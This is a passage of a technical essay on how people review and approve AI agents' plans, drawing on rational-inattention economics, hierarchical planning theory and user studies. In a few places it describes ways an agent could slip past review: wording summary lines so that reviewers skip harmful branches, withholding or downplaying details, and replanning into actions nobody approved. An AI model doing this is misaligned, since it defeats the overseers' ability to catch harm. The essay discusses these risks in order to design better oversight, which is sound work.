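An even chance of a bad plan has an entropy of 0.69, while a 1% chance has an entropy of only 0.056. The effort of learning is λ times the average fall in entropy, so λ is the effort required per unit of information. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a practical reason for this measure. If a person learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each take the same effort, the measure is proportional to the number of questions they expect to need.

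Now take a reviewer who gains b by approving a good plan, loses L by approving a bad one, and gets nothing by refusing. Before reading, the reviewer thinks that the plan is bad with probability q. Matějka and McKay prove that such a problem reduces to choosing how often to take each action overall. Here that is one number, the share A of plans that the reviewer approves. The best A maximizes:

(1−q) ln(A·e^(b/λ) + 1 − A) + q ln(A·e^(−L/λ) + 1 − A)

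A reviewer who approves every plan has A = 1, and has no use for information about any of them. To see when this is best, take the slope of the expression at A = 1, which is 1 − (1−q)e^(−b/λ) − q·e^(L/λ). The expression curves downward everywhere, so if it is still rising or level at A = 1, no smaller A can do better. Approving unread is therefore optimal when:

(1−q)e^(−b/λ) + q·e^(L/λ) ≤ 1

Suppose a good plan has a payoff of 1, a bad one has a payoff of −20, and one plan in a hundred is bad. Another of Matějka and McKay's formulas gives the probability that the reviewer approves a plan whose true payoff is v as A·e^(v/λ) / (A·e^(v/λ) + 1 − A).

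| Price of information, λ | Left side of the condition | Bad plans approved | Good plans refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.57 | 3% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.36 | 32% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 1.03 | 79% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 100% | 0% |

The reviewer stops looking once λ reaches about 7.8, but has mostly stopped reading carefully before then. At λ = 5, the reviewer still looks but approves about a third of the bad plans.

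The reviewer approves these bad plans because catching all of them would take more attention than it is worth, not out of laziness in the ordinary sense. Approving everything gives an average payoff of 0.79 per plan, and knowing for certain which plans are bad would raise this to 0.99. At λ = 5, the attention needed for certainty would carry a penalty of 0.28, more than the 0.20 gain. A partial check carries a penalty of about 0.08 and leaves a net payoff of 0.81, slightly better than not looking.

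Higher stakes make people review more carefully. As Matějka and McKay point out, multiplying all the payoffs by some number has the same effect as dividing λ by that number. If b and L both doubled, the reviewer with λ = 10 would behave like the one with λ = 5. But L has to be the loss the reviewer feels. If the company loses 20 from a bad plan and the reviewer feels only half of that, the left side at λ = 5 falls to 0.88, and the reviewer approves the plan without reading it.

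In this model, a more reliable agent does not always make approved plans safer. At λ = 5, the reviewer reads only when q is between about 0.34% and 18%. The reviewer does best to approve plans unread below that range and refuse them unread above it. Within the range, the share of bad plans among those approved stays at about 1 in 300. So if the agent improves from one bad plan in 100 to one in 300, the reviewer reads less and approved plans are no safer. Further improvement does make them safer, because the reviewer has already stopped reading and cannot cut back further.

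Economists have found the same pattern in other decisions. *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 2017) describes "sweet" conditions, in which people invest without gathering information, and "sour" ones, in which they neither gather information nor invest. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes how people do not consider some options because they will never choose them. A reviewer who approves every plan treats refusal this way, even though it is still available.

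### Counting red balls for money

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the model on students in New York. Each student saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and made a choice whose payoff depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time, but very few did.

In the most relevant experiment, 52 students had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer added between 5 and 95 percentage points to their chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. For 81% of the students, the choices were statistically consistent with weighing the effort of paying attention against the reward and then making sensible use of what they had learned.

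The entropy cost did much worse. It predicts that someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points will be right practically all the time for 95. This comparison is rough because averages mix people with different costs, but individual students fell short too. Of 221 comparisons between reward levels, 66 showed a student improving significantly less than predicted and only 8 showed a student improving more. A company that raises the stakes for its reviewers should therefore expect some improvement, but much less than the entropy cost implies.

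Another experiment came close to testing unread approval. Fifty-four students learned in advance how likely each answer was, with the likelier one ranging from 50% to 85%. Dean and Neligh used each student's choices at even odds to predict when that student should stop looking and always choose the likelier answer. Only 27% to 35% of the students who should have stopped did so, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. Students therefore stopped more often when the prediction said they should, but people don't switch as sharply as the inequality suggests.

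The same experiment gave some support to the claim that people read less when an agent is more reliable. Students who kept looking should have been about equally sure of the answer they chose, whatever the starting odds. Dean and Neligh found no significant difference in five of six comparisons.

The entropy cost also does not account for how hard two possibilities are to tell apart. In an experiment with 23 students, accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50, although the entropy cost predicts no effect. This matters for plans because a 1% risk has the same entropy whether the evidence is on one line or scattered over 72. Dean and Neligh (2023) reach the same conclusion in the published version, where the best fit is a more general cost that allows some possibilities to be harder to distinguish and accuracy to respond differently to rewards.

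One way to keep the simple formula is to let λ depend on the display. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) does this, on the grounds that clearly organized information takes little effort to understand. Listing actions 23 and 95 together under "What happens to customer records" would then lower λ for that hazard. Nobody has measured λ for plans, so the values of 5 and 10 are only illustrations.

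People who depend on a reviewer may not account for any of this. In the experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), incentives clearly changed people's accuracy, but few participants consistently understood even the direction of the change. A manager who starts paying reviewers by the number of plans they process might likewise trust their approvals as much as before.

### When an adviser should leave something out

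An adviser might help a reviewer more by limiting what there is to read than by leaving the reviewer to choose from everything. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study an adviser who wants the reader to decide well but gives no weight to the reader's effort. They prove that full information is always best when there is only one issue. With several issues, withholding some information can help by getting the reader to pay attention to the rest.

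When a reader has only one question to answer, such as whether a plan is good or bad, everything they learn helps answer it. A reader who has to divide attention among several questions may settle for a mix of information that takes little effort to absorb but isn't the most useful for the decision.

*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same three economists, uses the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. Every statement in the exam is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student answers with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks according to the square of the error. The effort of learning equals κ times the squared distance the student's beliefs move.

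Suppose a third of the statements are of each kind, and κ is 0.6. If the teacher provides everything, the student does best to learn only which way each statement leans, and to assign the uncertain ones to either side at random. The student then answers 2/3 or −2/3, with an average squared error of 0.222.

Suppose the teacher labels 7% of the true statements and 7% of the false ones as "uncertain". The student then learns all three labels and answers 1, −1 or 0. It makes mistakes only on the mislabelled statements, and the average squared error falls to 0.047.

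This works because the student will distinguish two labels only if their answers differ enough relative to the difference in beliefs. The answer to an "uncertain" statement is still 0, but the label is now less definite, so it takes less attention to learn. Lipnowski and colleagues call this downplaying. When attention takes more effort, the best policy is to exaggerate by presenting uncertain statements as leaning one way.

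Lipnowski and colleagues cite a legal example, from Lester, Persico and Visschers, that is closer to ordinary practice. A judge decides what evidence a jury may consider. Examining evidence takes effort, so the jurors choose which of the permitted evidence to examine. In some of their examples, excluding evidence leads to fewer sentencing errors.

If a reviewer has to judge the database plan's schedule, price and safety, omitting a long comparison of schedules may help them notice the deletion. But an agent that hasn't noticed the danger to the archived accounts could use the same reasoning to remove the line that reveals it. Calling a known danger "uncertain" would also be false, even if it improved decisions on average.

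An expandable view is a compromise, because it keeps the schedule comparison available but makes reaching it take slightly more effort. It redirects attention less than withholding the comparison, as in the theorem, because the reviewer can still open it and spend ten minutes on it.

Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, model a reader who spends effort working out what an adviser's message says, rather than learning about the world from data. That seems closer to reading a long plan. They also find that an adviser who shares the reader's aims has reason to manage the reader's attention when the reader has several tasks. They add that such an adviser will be tempted to exaggerate, so it helps if the adviser can commit to a reporting rule in advance. A simple commitment for an agent would be to label actions "irreversible" only if nobody can undo them.

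### When to check a running agent

A reviewer can also spread attention over time by checking the agent's work as it proceeds. Zhou and colleagues first studied eight people who used three commercial or open agents. Seven disliked that they could confirm the result only at the end. When something was wrong, they usually searched the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

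The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time to finish a task correctly, given that the user will next check after step j. It adds three things:

- the time to check step j
- the chance that everything up to j is correct, times the expected time to finish from there
- for each step where the first error might be, the chance of that error times the time to find it, correct it, redo the steps up to j and finish the task

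A computer finds where to place the checks by working backwards from the last step, which is always checked, and calculating the best next check from each earlier point. Checks should be more frequent when steps are less accurate or take longer to redo.

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, and that the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip ahead when looking for an error. It also assumes that an error spoils the steps that follow, and that once the user has confirmed a step, everything before it counts as correct.

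Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task, both with the model's checks and with a single check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Chance that a step is correct | Time saved by the model's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7% |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 16% |

The average time fell 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. It fell about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the model's checks and 7 preferred checking at the end.

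This is reasonable evidence that some intermediate checks beat none for an agent that often fails. It is weaker evidence for the model, because participants didn't try a simple alternative such as checking halfway. Zhou and colleagues compared other schedules only in simulations. Six of each person's seven runs contained an error, and checks would save less rework with an agent that rarely fails.

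This model accounts only for time, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. In a shopping task, discovering an error late means waiting while the agent fills the basket again. Action 95 deletes the only remaining copy, so waiting can't fix an error discovered afterward. Zhou and colleagues propose that future versions also account for money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

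The fourth assumption causes more trouble for the database plan. A reviewer who checks the end of stage 2 confirms it, because the agent has copied the active accounts exactly as planned. At stage 5, the reviewer looks only at what has happened since the last check. In the experiment, the average check was 38% shorter with the model's schedule because people needed to consider only the most recent steps. That saves time when errors are local, but it takes away the reviewer's opportunity to connect action 95 with action 23.

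### Where the probabilities come from

All of these calculations need numbers that a reviewer rarely has. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's published accuracy and updating it with experience. If the starting estimate counts as 9 successes and 1 failure, the estimated chance of success is 90%, and ten more successes raise it to 95% (19 out of 20). This works for an agent that gets one step in ten wrong, because failures soon show up.

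Rare disasters are much harder to estimate. After a hundred plans in a row without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To skip stage 4 of the database plan, the reviewer would need evidence that the chance of a serious mistake there is below 1 in 1,500, which would take about 4,500 similar plans without one. Few companies will have that record. When the possible loss is this large and reading the stage costs $20, it usually makes sense to read it.

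A mistaken belief can also protect itself. Take the reviewer with λ = 10 who thinks that 1% of plans are bad and so approves them unread. If the true figure is 5%, approving everything has an average payoff of −0.05, which is worse than refusing every plan. Someone who knew this would start reading, but a reviewer who doesn't read will find out only from the losses. (A long series of harmless approvals may also make the reviewer's estimate of q too low.)

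The models also depend on the agent describing its plan honestly. A reviewer has to estimate p and L for a closed branch from its summary line, and "Clear old storage" suggests a small loss. An agent with aims of its own could word these lines to keep the reviewer from opening certain branches. The company can estimate L better than the agent can, because it knows what its records are worth and can use ordinary software to list every action that deletes them.

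## When approving an abstract plan covers its details

A reviewer could safely leave a branch closed if its summary line guaranteed something about every way of carrying it out. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for sequences of actions, have studied how abstract plans relate to detailed ones since the 1970s. They mostly wanted to find plans faster, so their best-known theorems concern whether a program can turn an outline into a working plan. A reviewer instead needs a guarantee about harm, which some of the later theories can be adapted to provide.

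### From ABSTRIPS to downward refinement

In automated planning, an action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. ABSTRIPS, a planner that Earl Sacerdoti published in 1974, first ignores some of the preconditions. It finds a plan for this easier problem, then inserts actions to satisfy the preconditions it ignored (Helmert 2011, *The Fast Downward Planning System*). Suppose that switching traffic to a new database requires a finished copy of the records and a booked maintenance window. A planner that ignores the booking first produces "copy, then switch", then inserts "book the window" before the switch.

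An abstract plan that ignores some preconditions may be useless, because meeting the ones for its first action can be harder than solving the original problem directly. Researchers therefore tried to define what a good abstraction should preserve.

An abstraction has the upward solution property, defined by Josh Tenenberg, if every problem with a detailed solution also has an abstract one. ABSTRIPS has this property because ignoring preconditions only makes a problem easier. If the company can move its database with a booked window, it can also move it when no booking is required. A planner that finds no outline can therefore stop looking for a detailed plan. But the property doesn't guarantee that an outline the planner does find can be turned into a detailed plan.

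Craig Knoblock's ordered monotonicity property connects the abstract and detailed plans more closely. It holds, roughly, if the planner can build any detailed solution from some abstract one by adding actions, while the abstract actions stay in place and still serve a purpose. In Helmert's example of a postal service, a parcel for another city travels by car, truck and car again, so its abstract plan consists of three loadings and three unloadings. The planner adds the driving later, which leaves those six steps unchanged because driving doesn't load or unload anything. Knoblock proved that the property holds whenever changing a fact that the abstract plan ignores (where the vehicles are) never depends on a fact that it keeps (where the parcels are).

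*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines the guarantee closest to what someone reading an outline would hope for. When the property holds and a detailed solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one without going back to change the outline.

A small example from Bergmann and Wilke's *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* shows how this can fail. It amounts to three switches, all off, and the goal is to have only switch 3 on. The switches obey these rules:

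- Switch 1 moves only when exactly one of the other two is on.
- Switch 2 moves only when switches 1 and 3 are in the same position.
- Switch 3 moves only when at least one of the others is on.

The solution takes five moves: 2 on, 1 on, 3 on, 2 off, 1 off. If a planner leaves switch 1 out of the problem, the other two seem free to move at any time, and the shortest outline is the single move "turn on switch 3". Adding moves of switch 1 can't turn this outline into a solution, because neither switch 1 nor switch 3 can move at the start. A longer outline (2 on, 3 on, 2 off) does have a refinement, so the upward solution property holds while the downward refinement property fails. But a planner that looks for the shortest outline will choose the single move instead.

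Helmert writes that the downward refinement property can rarely be guaranteed in practice. Bacchus and Yang give conditions that guarantee it and that a computer can check quickly, although a hierarchy that fails them might still have the property.

### When a refinement may fail

Bacchus and Yang's longer article, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, examines what happens without the property. They had noticed that planners with several levels were sometimes slower than planners with one, contrary to the theory of the time, which assumed that every outline could be filled in to make a working plan.

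In their model, each abstract plan has a probability p of being refinable to the next level down, and B candidate refinements. An outline two levels above the actions, such as the five stages of the database plan, leads to a working plan only if it is refinable itself and at least one of its candidates is refinable in turn. The probability of this is:

p × (1 − (1 − p)^B)

With three candidates, the chance that an outline has a working refinement is about 90% if p is 0.9, 44% if p is 0.5, and 10% if p is 0.2. These values are illustrative. Even at p = 0.9, a reviewer should expect about one in ten approved outlines to have no working refinement. When that happens, the agent must either stop or change what the reviewer approved.

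Planning is hardest when p lies between 1/B and 1. If refinement nearly always fails, the planner discovers each dead end quickly, and if it always succeeds, there are no dead ends. In between, the planner can work out an outline in great detail before finding that it can't be completed. Each additional level then multiplies the work by roughly pB, on top of the usual growth. If p is 0.5 and B is 20, that factor is ten. Because B is usually large, Bacchus and Yang expect most hierarchies without the downward refinement property to fall in this range. Their model also assumes that the planner can fill each gap in an outline separately, and they warn that a hierarchy can lose all its advantage when the gaps interact.

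One of their results is that, for a given set of refinement probabilities, a planner generally wastes less work if the least certain refinements come at the top of the hierarchy and the safest at the bottom. In the database plan, the agent would determine whether the new database can store every record before scheduling the copying. This order would also help with review, because it would put the doubtful decisions on the lines that a reviewer reads first.

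### "Some refinement" and "every refinement"

All three properties are about reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is that customers use the new database and the old one is off, and the plan includes the line "Retire the old system". The agent can refine this line by moving the snapshots to cheap archive storage or by deleting them. Both refinements reach the goal, so the line passes the test of downward refinement, and a planner that prefers short plans will delete the snapshots if that takes fewer actions.

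The company also cares about a condition, C: every customer record still exists somewhere. The planner and the reviewer therefore need different statements to be true:

- For the planner, some permitted refinement reaches the goal.
- For the reviewer, every permitted refinement keeps C.

The reviewer actually needs both, because the second statement is trivially true of a line that the agent has no way of carrying out.

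Neither line on its own determines whether the records survive, because that depends on the refinement of stage 2 as well.

| "Copy the records" | "Retire the old system" | Reaches the goal? | Where the archived accounts end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all accounts | Archive the snapshots | Yes | New database and snapshots |
| Copy all accounts | Delete the snapshots | Yes | New database |
| Copy active accounts only | Archive the snapshots | Yes | Snapshots |
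| Copy active accounts only | Delete the snapshots | Yes | Nowhere |

A reviewer who approves the two lines as written permits all four combinations. Copying fewer accounts saves time and deleting the snapshots saves space, so an agent that values efficiency will tend to choose the combination that loses the records. The risk with such an agent is therefore higher than the one in four that random choice would give.

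Torlak's lecture slides on checking programs, *Angelic Execution*, describe two uses of a solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. The solver acts as a demonic oracle when it looks for a case that violates the specification, and as an angelic oracle when it looks for a run that satisfies it. A planner needs the angelic search to find a run that works, while a reviewer needs the demonic search to find a case that fails. For the database plan, a demonic search would return the last row of the table, which an agent could describe to the reviewer in one sentence instead of showing 100 actions.

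Planning researchers draw a similar distinction when the uncertainty comes from the world. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) calls a plan optimistic if at least one possible course of events leads to the goal, and secure if every possible one does. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) contrasts optimistic planning with "strong" planning in much the same way. These definitions still concern the goal, but a company can make C part of the goal. A checker can then treat the agent's choice of refinement as another uncertain event.

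### Bounds on where a step can lead

Even a plan of 25 steps can have far too many refinements to check one at a time. Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe developed angelic semantics, a way to reason about a high-level action without listing its refinements. Wolfe's thesis, *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key. A planner has to be able to recognize that a high-level plan for earning the degree works before it considers the keystrokes.

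Angelic semantics describes a high-level action by its reachable set, which contains every state that some refinement could end in. The agent chooses the refinement, so a plan works if its reachable set includes at least one goal state. The theory is called "angelic" because it assumes the agent will choose in its own best interest, which may differ from the reviewer's.

The exact reachable set is often too hard to compute, so the planner approximates it with two simpler sets. The inner set contains only states the plan can reach. The outer set contains every state the plan can reach, and perhaps some it can't. If the inner set includes a goal state, some refinement of the plan works. If the outer set includes no goal state, no refinement works. In any other case, the planner has to look at more detail.

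The same two sets can answer the reviewer's question if a checker reads them the other way round:

- If every state in the outer set satisfies C, every refinement keeps C, and the reviewer can leave the line closed as far as C is concerned.
- If the inner set includes a state that violates C, at least one refinement does the harm, and the agent should make the line more specific.
- If only the outer set includes such a state, the danger may not be real, and the agent should work out more detail before troubling anyone.

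However tightly the planner draws the outer set for "copy the records, then retire the old system", it includes the state with no archived accounts, because a permitted refinement leads there. An angelic planner would accept the plan anyway, since it needs only one good outcome, but a checker could flag it. The third case can burden the reviewer, because a loosely drawn outer set will cause alarms about states that no refinement reaches. Clinicians' experience with computer warnings suggests that people come to ignore alarms that are usually false.

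A program can also calculate a compound step's preconditions and effects from the steps below it. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (De Silva, Sardina and Padgham, 2017) presents algorithms for doing this. Conny Olz, Susanne Biundo and Pascal Bercher have studied the same kind of inference for hierarchies in which a task can contain itself. A display for reviewers would have to list possible effects as well as guaranteed ones. "Retire the old system" is guaranteed to switch off the old database, but it may also cause the loss of the snapshots, and a summary of guaranteed effects would leave that out.

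### When all refinements agree

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) contains the strongest theorem of this kind. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. Banihashemi and colleagues write a high-level and a low-level model of the same task. A mapping between the models translates each high-level action into a small low-level program that may leave choices open, and each high-level fact into a low-level condition.

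In one example, a shipment has to get from a warehouse to a café. At the high level, the agent takes route A, takes route C and delivers the shipment. At the low level, it drives along particular roads, unloads the shipment and gets a signature. The high-level term "delivered" translates into "unloaded and signed for" at the low level.

The high-level model is a sound abstraction if, for every way the low-level world might be, there is a matching high-level version in which the same high-level actions are possible and the same high-level facts hold, both at the start and after each action. This guarantees the planner that a high-level plan which reaches its goal has some refinement that does too. Banihashemi and colleagues also prove that all completed refinements of the same high-level plan agree on every high-level fact, so if one of them gets the shipment delivered, they all do.

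This turns "some" into "every", but only for facts in the high-level model. The shipment model doesn't include which roads the driver used, so a company that had promised residents to keep its vans out of a certain street couldn't use the theorem to check whether they stayed out.

The company can fix this by adding the condition to the high-level model. Suppose it adds C, that every customer record still exists somewhere, to the high-level facts for the database plan. The refinements in the table now differ on a high-level fact, so by the theorem the abstraction isn't sound, and a correct check won't certify it. The agent has to replace one of the two lines with something more specific, such as "Copy all accounts" or "Retire the old system and keep the snapshots", but can leave the other vague. The outline becomes more detailed only where the refinements differ on something the company has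 said it cares about. The requirement applies to sequences of actions as well as single ones, so it covers cross-branch hazards, which a stage-by-stage check would miss.

The agreement holds only at the end of each high-level action that the agent completes. If the agent leaves an export of customer data on a shared disk for an hour and then deletes it, the high-level facts are the same as if the file had never existed. An agent that crashes halfway through stage 5 may leave the system in a state that the theorem doesn't cover.

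A sound abstraction can also leave open a question that the detailed model settles. In the shipment example, priority shipments are not allowed to take route B. The high-level model doesn't specify whether this shipment has priority, but the low-level model lists it as an express shipment, which means it has priority. Route B therefore looks possible at the high level although no refinement allows it. Banihashemi and colleagues call an abstraction complete if the high-level model settles every high-level question that the low-level model does. With a complete abstraction, an outline would not leave a reviewer uncertain whether records will survive when the agent's detailed model already shows that they won't.

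The framework treats each low-level action as having a single, predictable result. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends it to actions whose outcome depends partly on the environment, such as a repair that may fail. If the agent has a high-level strategy that works however the environment responds, it also has at least one low-level strategy that carries it out however the environment responds. This does not guarantee that every low-level way of pursuing the high-level strategy will work.

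### What a check costs and what it assumes

Programs can do some of these checks. Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, use regression, which works backwards from a condition to what must have been true earlier. Where the agent has a choice, one form of regression joins the options' requirements with "or" to find when at least one execution succeeds, while another joins them with "and" to find when every execution does.

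For the database plan, the archived accounts must be in the new database or in the snapshots after stage 5. Working backwards through that stage gives a requirement for each refinement:

| Refinement of "Retire the old system" | What must be true before stage 5 |
|---|---|
| Archive the snapshots | The accounts are in the new database or in the snapshots |
| Delete the snapshots | The accounts are in the new database |
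| Some refinement is safe ("or") | The accounts are in the new database or in the snapshots |
| Every refinement is safe ("and") | The accounts are in the new database |

The last row is a single condition that the reviewer, or a short database query, can check before stage 5 without looking at that stage's details. The condition is true if stage 2 copies all accounts and false if it copies only the active ones. The plan's first line allows either, so approving the two lines as they stand is unsafe wherever the plan starts from. If the agent changes the first line to "Copy all accounts", the condition will always be true before stage 5.

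Cui and colleagues' program took seconds to confirm that the abstractions for seven planning problems were sound. Those were research examples, such as moving stacked blocks, so they give little reason to expect the same speed on a company's computer systems. Any abstraction that passes their test is sound, but the test can also reject some that are sound. Banihashemi and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions, and point out that these can be checked with standard verification methods. But the logic is so expressive that no algorithm can settle every question in it.

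Writing the model may well take more work than running the check. These guarantees all apply to the model, so if it omits the company's archived accounts, the database plan will pass. An agent that writes both the model and the plan could easily make the same omission in each. Somebody also has to state C, which takes real effort but is easier than spotting the hazard in a list of actions, because people who know the company's duties can write "no customer record may cease to exist" once and apply it to every later plan.

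Companies without a full model can skip the proof and restrict the permitted refinements directly, for instance by giving the agent an account that cannot delete snapshots. This removes the harmful refinement of "Retire the old system." The restriction protects the records only if the access controls work and the agent has no other way to delete them, but a reviewer can understand it without knowing any logic.

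### When the agent has to change the outline

Suppose the reviewer has approved the five stages, and in stage 2 the copying fails because the storage is full. The agent might copy the records in two batches, compressing the first before it starts the second. That is another refinement of "Copy the records", so the approval covers it just as it covered the original attempt. If the agent instead makes room by deleting the old snapshots, it moves an action from stage 5 to stage 2, before anyone has tested the copy. The reviewer approved the outline partly because testing came before switching and retiring the old system came last, and that reason no longer applies.

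Ordered monotonicity suggests a workable rule for telling the two cases apart. If the approved lines all remain in the same order, and the new actions change only things the outline ignored, the agent is still refining the approved plan. If it adds, removes or reorders anything at the level the reviewer read, it has written a new plan and needs a new approval. In the switch example, a planner that gets stuck on "turn on switch 3" and adds two moves of switch 2 needs a new approval. The plan keeps the same goal and the original move, but the reviewer approved only the move of switch 3.

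A guarantee for the old outline doesn't carry over to the new one. A checker has to run again, starting from the system's current state. If the agent has copied only the active accounts, a new plan that would have been harmless at the beginning may now be dangerous. The reviewer's second approval should therefore cover both what the agent has done and what it now proposes.

A sound abstraction should prevent this kind of interruption as long as the model is right. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that an agent can then refine a working high-level plan one action at a time, choosing each refinement independently, without backtracking. They also identify conditions under which every low-level sequence of actions corresponds to exactly one high-level sequence. A monitoring program could use this to tell a manager in high-level terms what the agent is doing, and to raise an alarm when the agent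 departs from the approved plan.

### Plans in ordinary language

Agents built on language models usually write their plans in ordinary language, without a model of preconditions and effects or a defined set of permitted refinements. Only the agent's own interpretation of the words then limits what it may do under each line of the plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) examined such plans on 104 tasks on live websites and compared them with high-level plans based on experts' annotations. They also had the agents write plans in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which each step has explicit preconditions and effects.

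One task was to search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The agent's plain-language step restricted the results to models "before 2015 (i.e., 2014 and earlier)", which drops the lower limit and excludes 2015. A busy reviewer could easily miss these errors. The step in formal notation made the same errors by filtering for "before 2015". In another task, the agent had to add the highest-rated activity to a wish list, and its PDDL plan contained the step "select_top_result". That step is correct only if the website has sorted the activities by rating. PDDL makes the agent state preconditions and effects, but it can't ensure that they are the right ones.

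Overall, the PDDL plans were shorter and closer to the human plans than the ordinary-language plans were. They averaged 4.4 steps, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary-language plans and 3.0 for the human plans. The following figures are for GPT-5 nano, a small and inexpensive model, and stronger models may do better.

| Comparison with the human plan | Ordinary language, first plan | Ordinary language, after replanning | PDDL, first plan | PDDL, after replanning |
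|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with a direct match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

A language model did the matching, and Aghzal and colleagues checked only a sample by hand. A step without a counterpart isn't necessarily wrong, and the revised PDDL plans may lack some steps because the agent had already completed them.

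Aghzal and colleagues report that one round of replanning substantially improved the agents' success, but the revised plans matched the human ones less often. Replanning can therefore help an agent finish its task while moving its plan further from what a person would have written, or perhaps approved. In these experiments, the agent itself judged whether the original plan was worth saving, then either proposed the next steps from where it was or wrote a new plan from scratch.

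That is reasonable in an experiment where nobody has to approve the plan. In a product, the same procedure would let the agent carry out a plan that no one had seen. A company could prevent this without formal proof by having separate software compare each revised list of steps with the approved one and pause the agent if they differ. But an exact comparison would pause the agent for every change of wording, and a looser one might treat "before 2015" as the same step as "between 1992 and 2015".

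## Methods that compute what to show

If an agent changes "between 1992 and 2015" to "before 2015", a reviewer should see that change, but an outline with fixed levels gives it no more prominence than any other line. Researchers have developed algorithms that choose which details to show. Some adapt the details to what the reader already knows, while others rank the parts of a plan by how much is at stake or how unusual they are.

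### Starting from the reviewer's question

*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) treats a person's understanding of a task as a simplified version of the agent's model. The model contains facts, such as "the copy is up to date", and actions that require or change them. Dropping a fact from every action gives a simpler model with fewer requirements. The models form a lattice, with the full model at the bottom, simpler ones above it, and a link between any two that differ by one fact.

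The agent doesn't know which of these models matches the reader, so it uses the reader's question as a clue. A reader who asks "Why not do it this way?" reveals a plan they believe would work.

During the cutover in stage 4 of the database plan, the agent stops new entries, waits for the copy to catch up, and gives the application the new database's address. Suppose there are three facts the reviewer may not know about: whether new entries have stopped, whether the copy is up to date, and whether the maintenance window is open. Keeping or dropping each one gives 2³ = 8 models. In the full model, the copy can catch up only after entries have stopped, and the address can change only when the copy is up to date and the window is open. The window is already open.

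If the reviewer asks "Why not just change the address?", the agent works out its answer in three steps:

1. It finds the models in which the reviewer's alternative would work. These are the four that leave out whether the copy is up to date.
2. It takes the simplest of the four, which contains none of the three facts.
3. It looks for the cheapest addition that makes the alternative fail. Adding the fact about entries changes nothing, because changing the address doesn't directly require it. Adding the window changes nothing either, because it is open. Adding "the copy is up to date" makes the alternative fail.

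So the agent explains only that the address can't change until the copy is up to date. A more knowledgeable reviewer might ask, "Why not let the copy catch up without stopping entries?" That alternative works in the four models that leave out whether entries have stopped, so the agent explains only that fact.

The agent can safely start from the simplest model because restoring a fact can add requirements but never remove them. An alternative that fails in the simplest model also fails in every more detailed one, including the reader's.

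These answers can be much shorter than a full description. In tests on a planetary rover with one alternative to refute, the shortest explanation changed 3.6 items in the user's model on average, compared with about 169 for explaining everything the simplified models could leave out. Finding the shortest explanation gets slow when there are several alternatives, so Sreedharan and colleagues also tried a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the fact that refutes the most alternatives relative to the length it adds. On a satellite problem with four alternatives, this cut the search time by about 68% and made the explanations only 1.4% longer.

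In their user study, 28 students played a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing game, in which the player first had to turn on a switch. The students knew which actions they could take but not what the actions did or required. Whenever an action failed, half of the students saw the complete rules and the state of the game. The other half saw a simplified version built around one requirement the action had not met, with more detail after further failures.

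| Average result | Simplified explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 163.5 s | 200.9 s |
| Reported workload (higher means more) | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Mental demand, as part of that workload | 1.4 | 2.9 |

These results favour simplification, but with 14 people in each group and no statistical tests, the differences could be due to chance. The study also didn't test the search, because the researchers chose the requirement at random from those that had failed. And the students were learning the rules of a game, which is easier to do from a partial explanation than finding a hazard is.

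A more serious limitation for plan review is that the method waits for a question and then defends the plan. Suppose the reviewer asks, "Why not copy all the accounts?" That alternative works even in the full model, so no missing fact can refute it. In such cases, Sreedharan and colleagues have the agent show that the alternative is less efficient. The agent would correctly answer that copying every account takes longer, and the reviewer might then withdraw the suggestion that would have saved the records.

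The reader may also believe something false, and then their question is no longer a reliable clue to what they know. The agent can still refute the alternative, but it has to consider every fact in its model and may explain a lot that the reader already knows. Research on expertise reversal suggests that this repetition can make an expert's review worse.

### How people explain a worse plan

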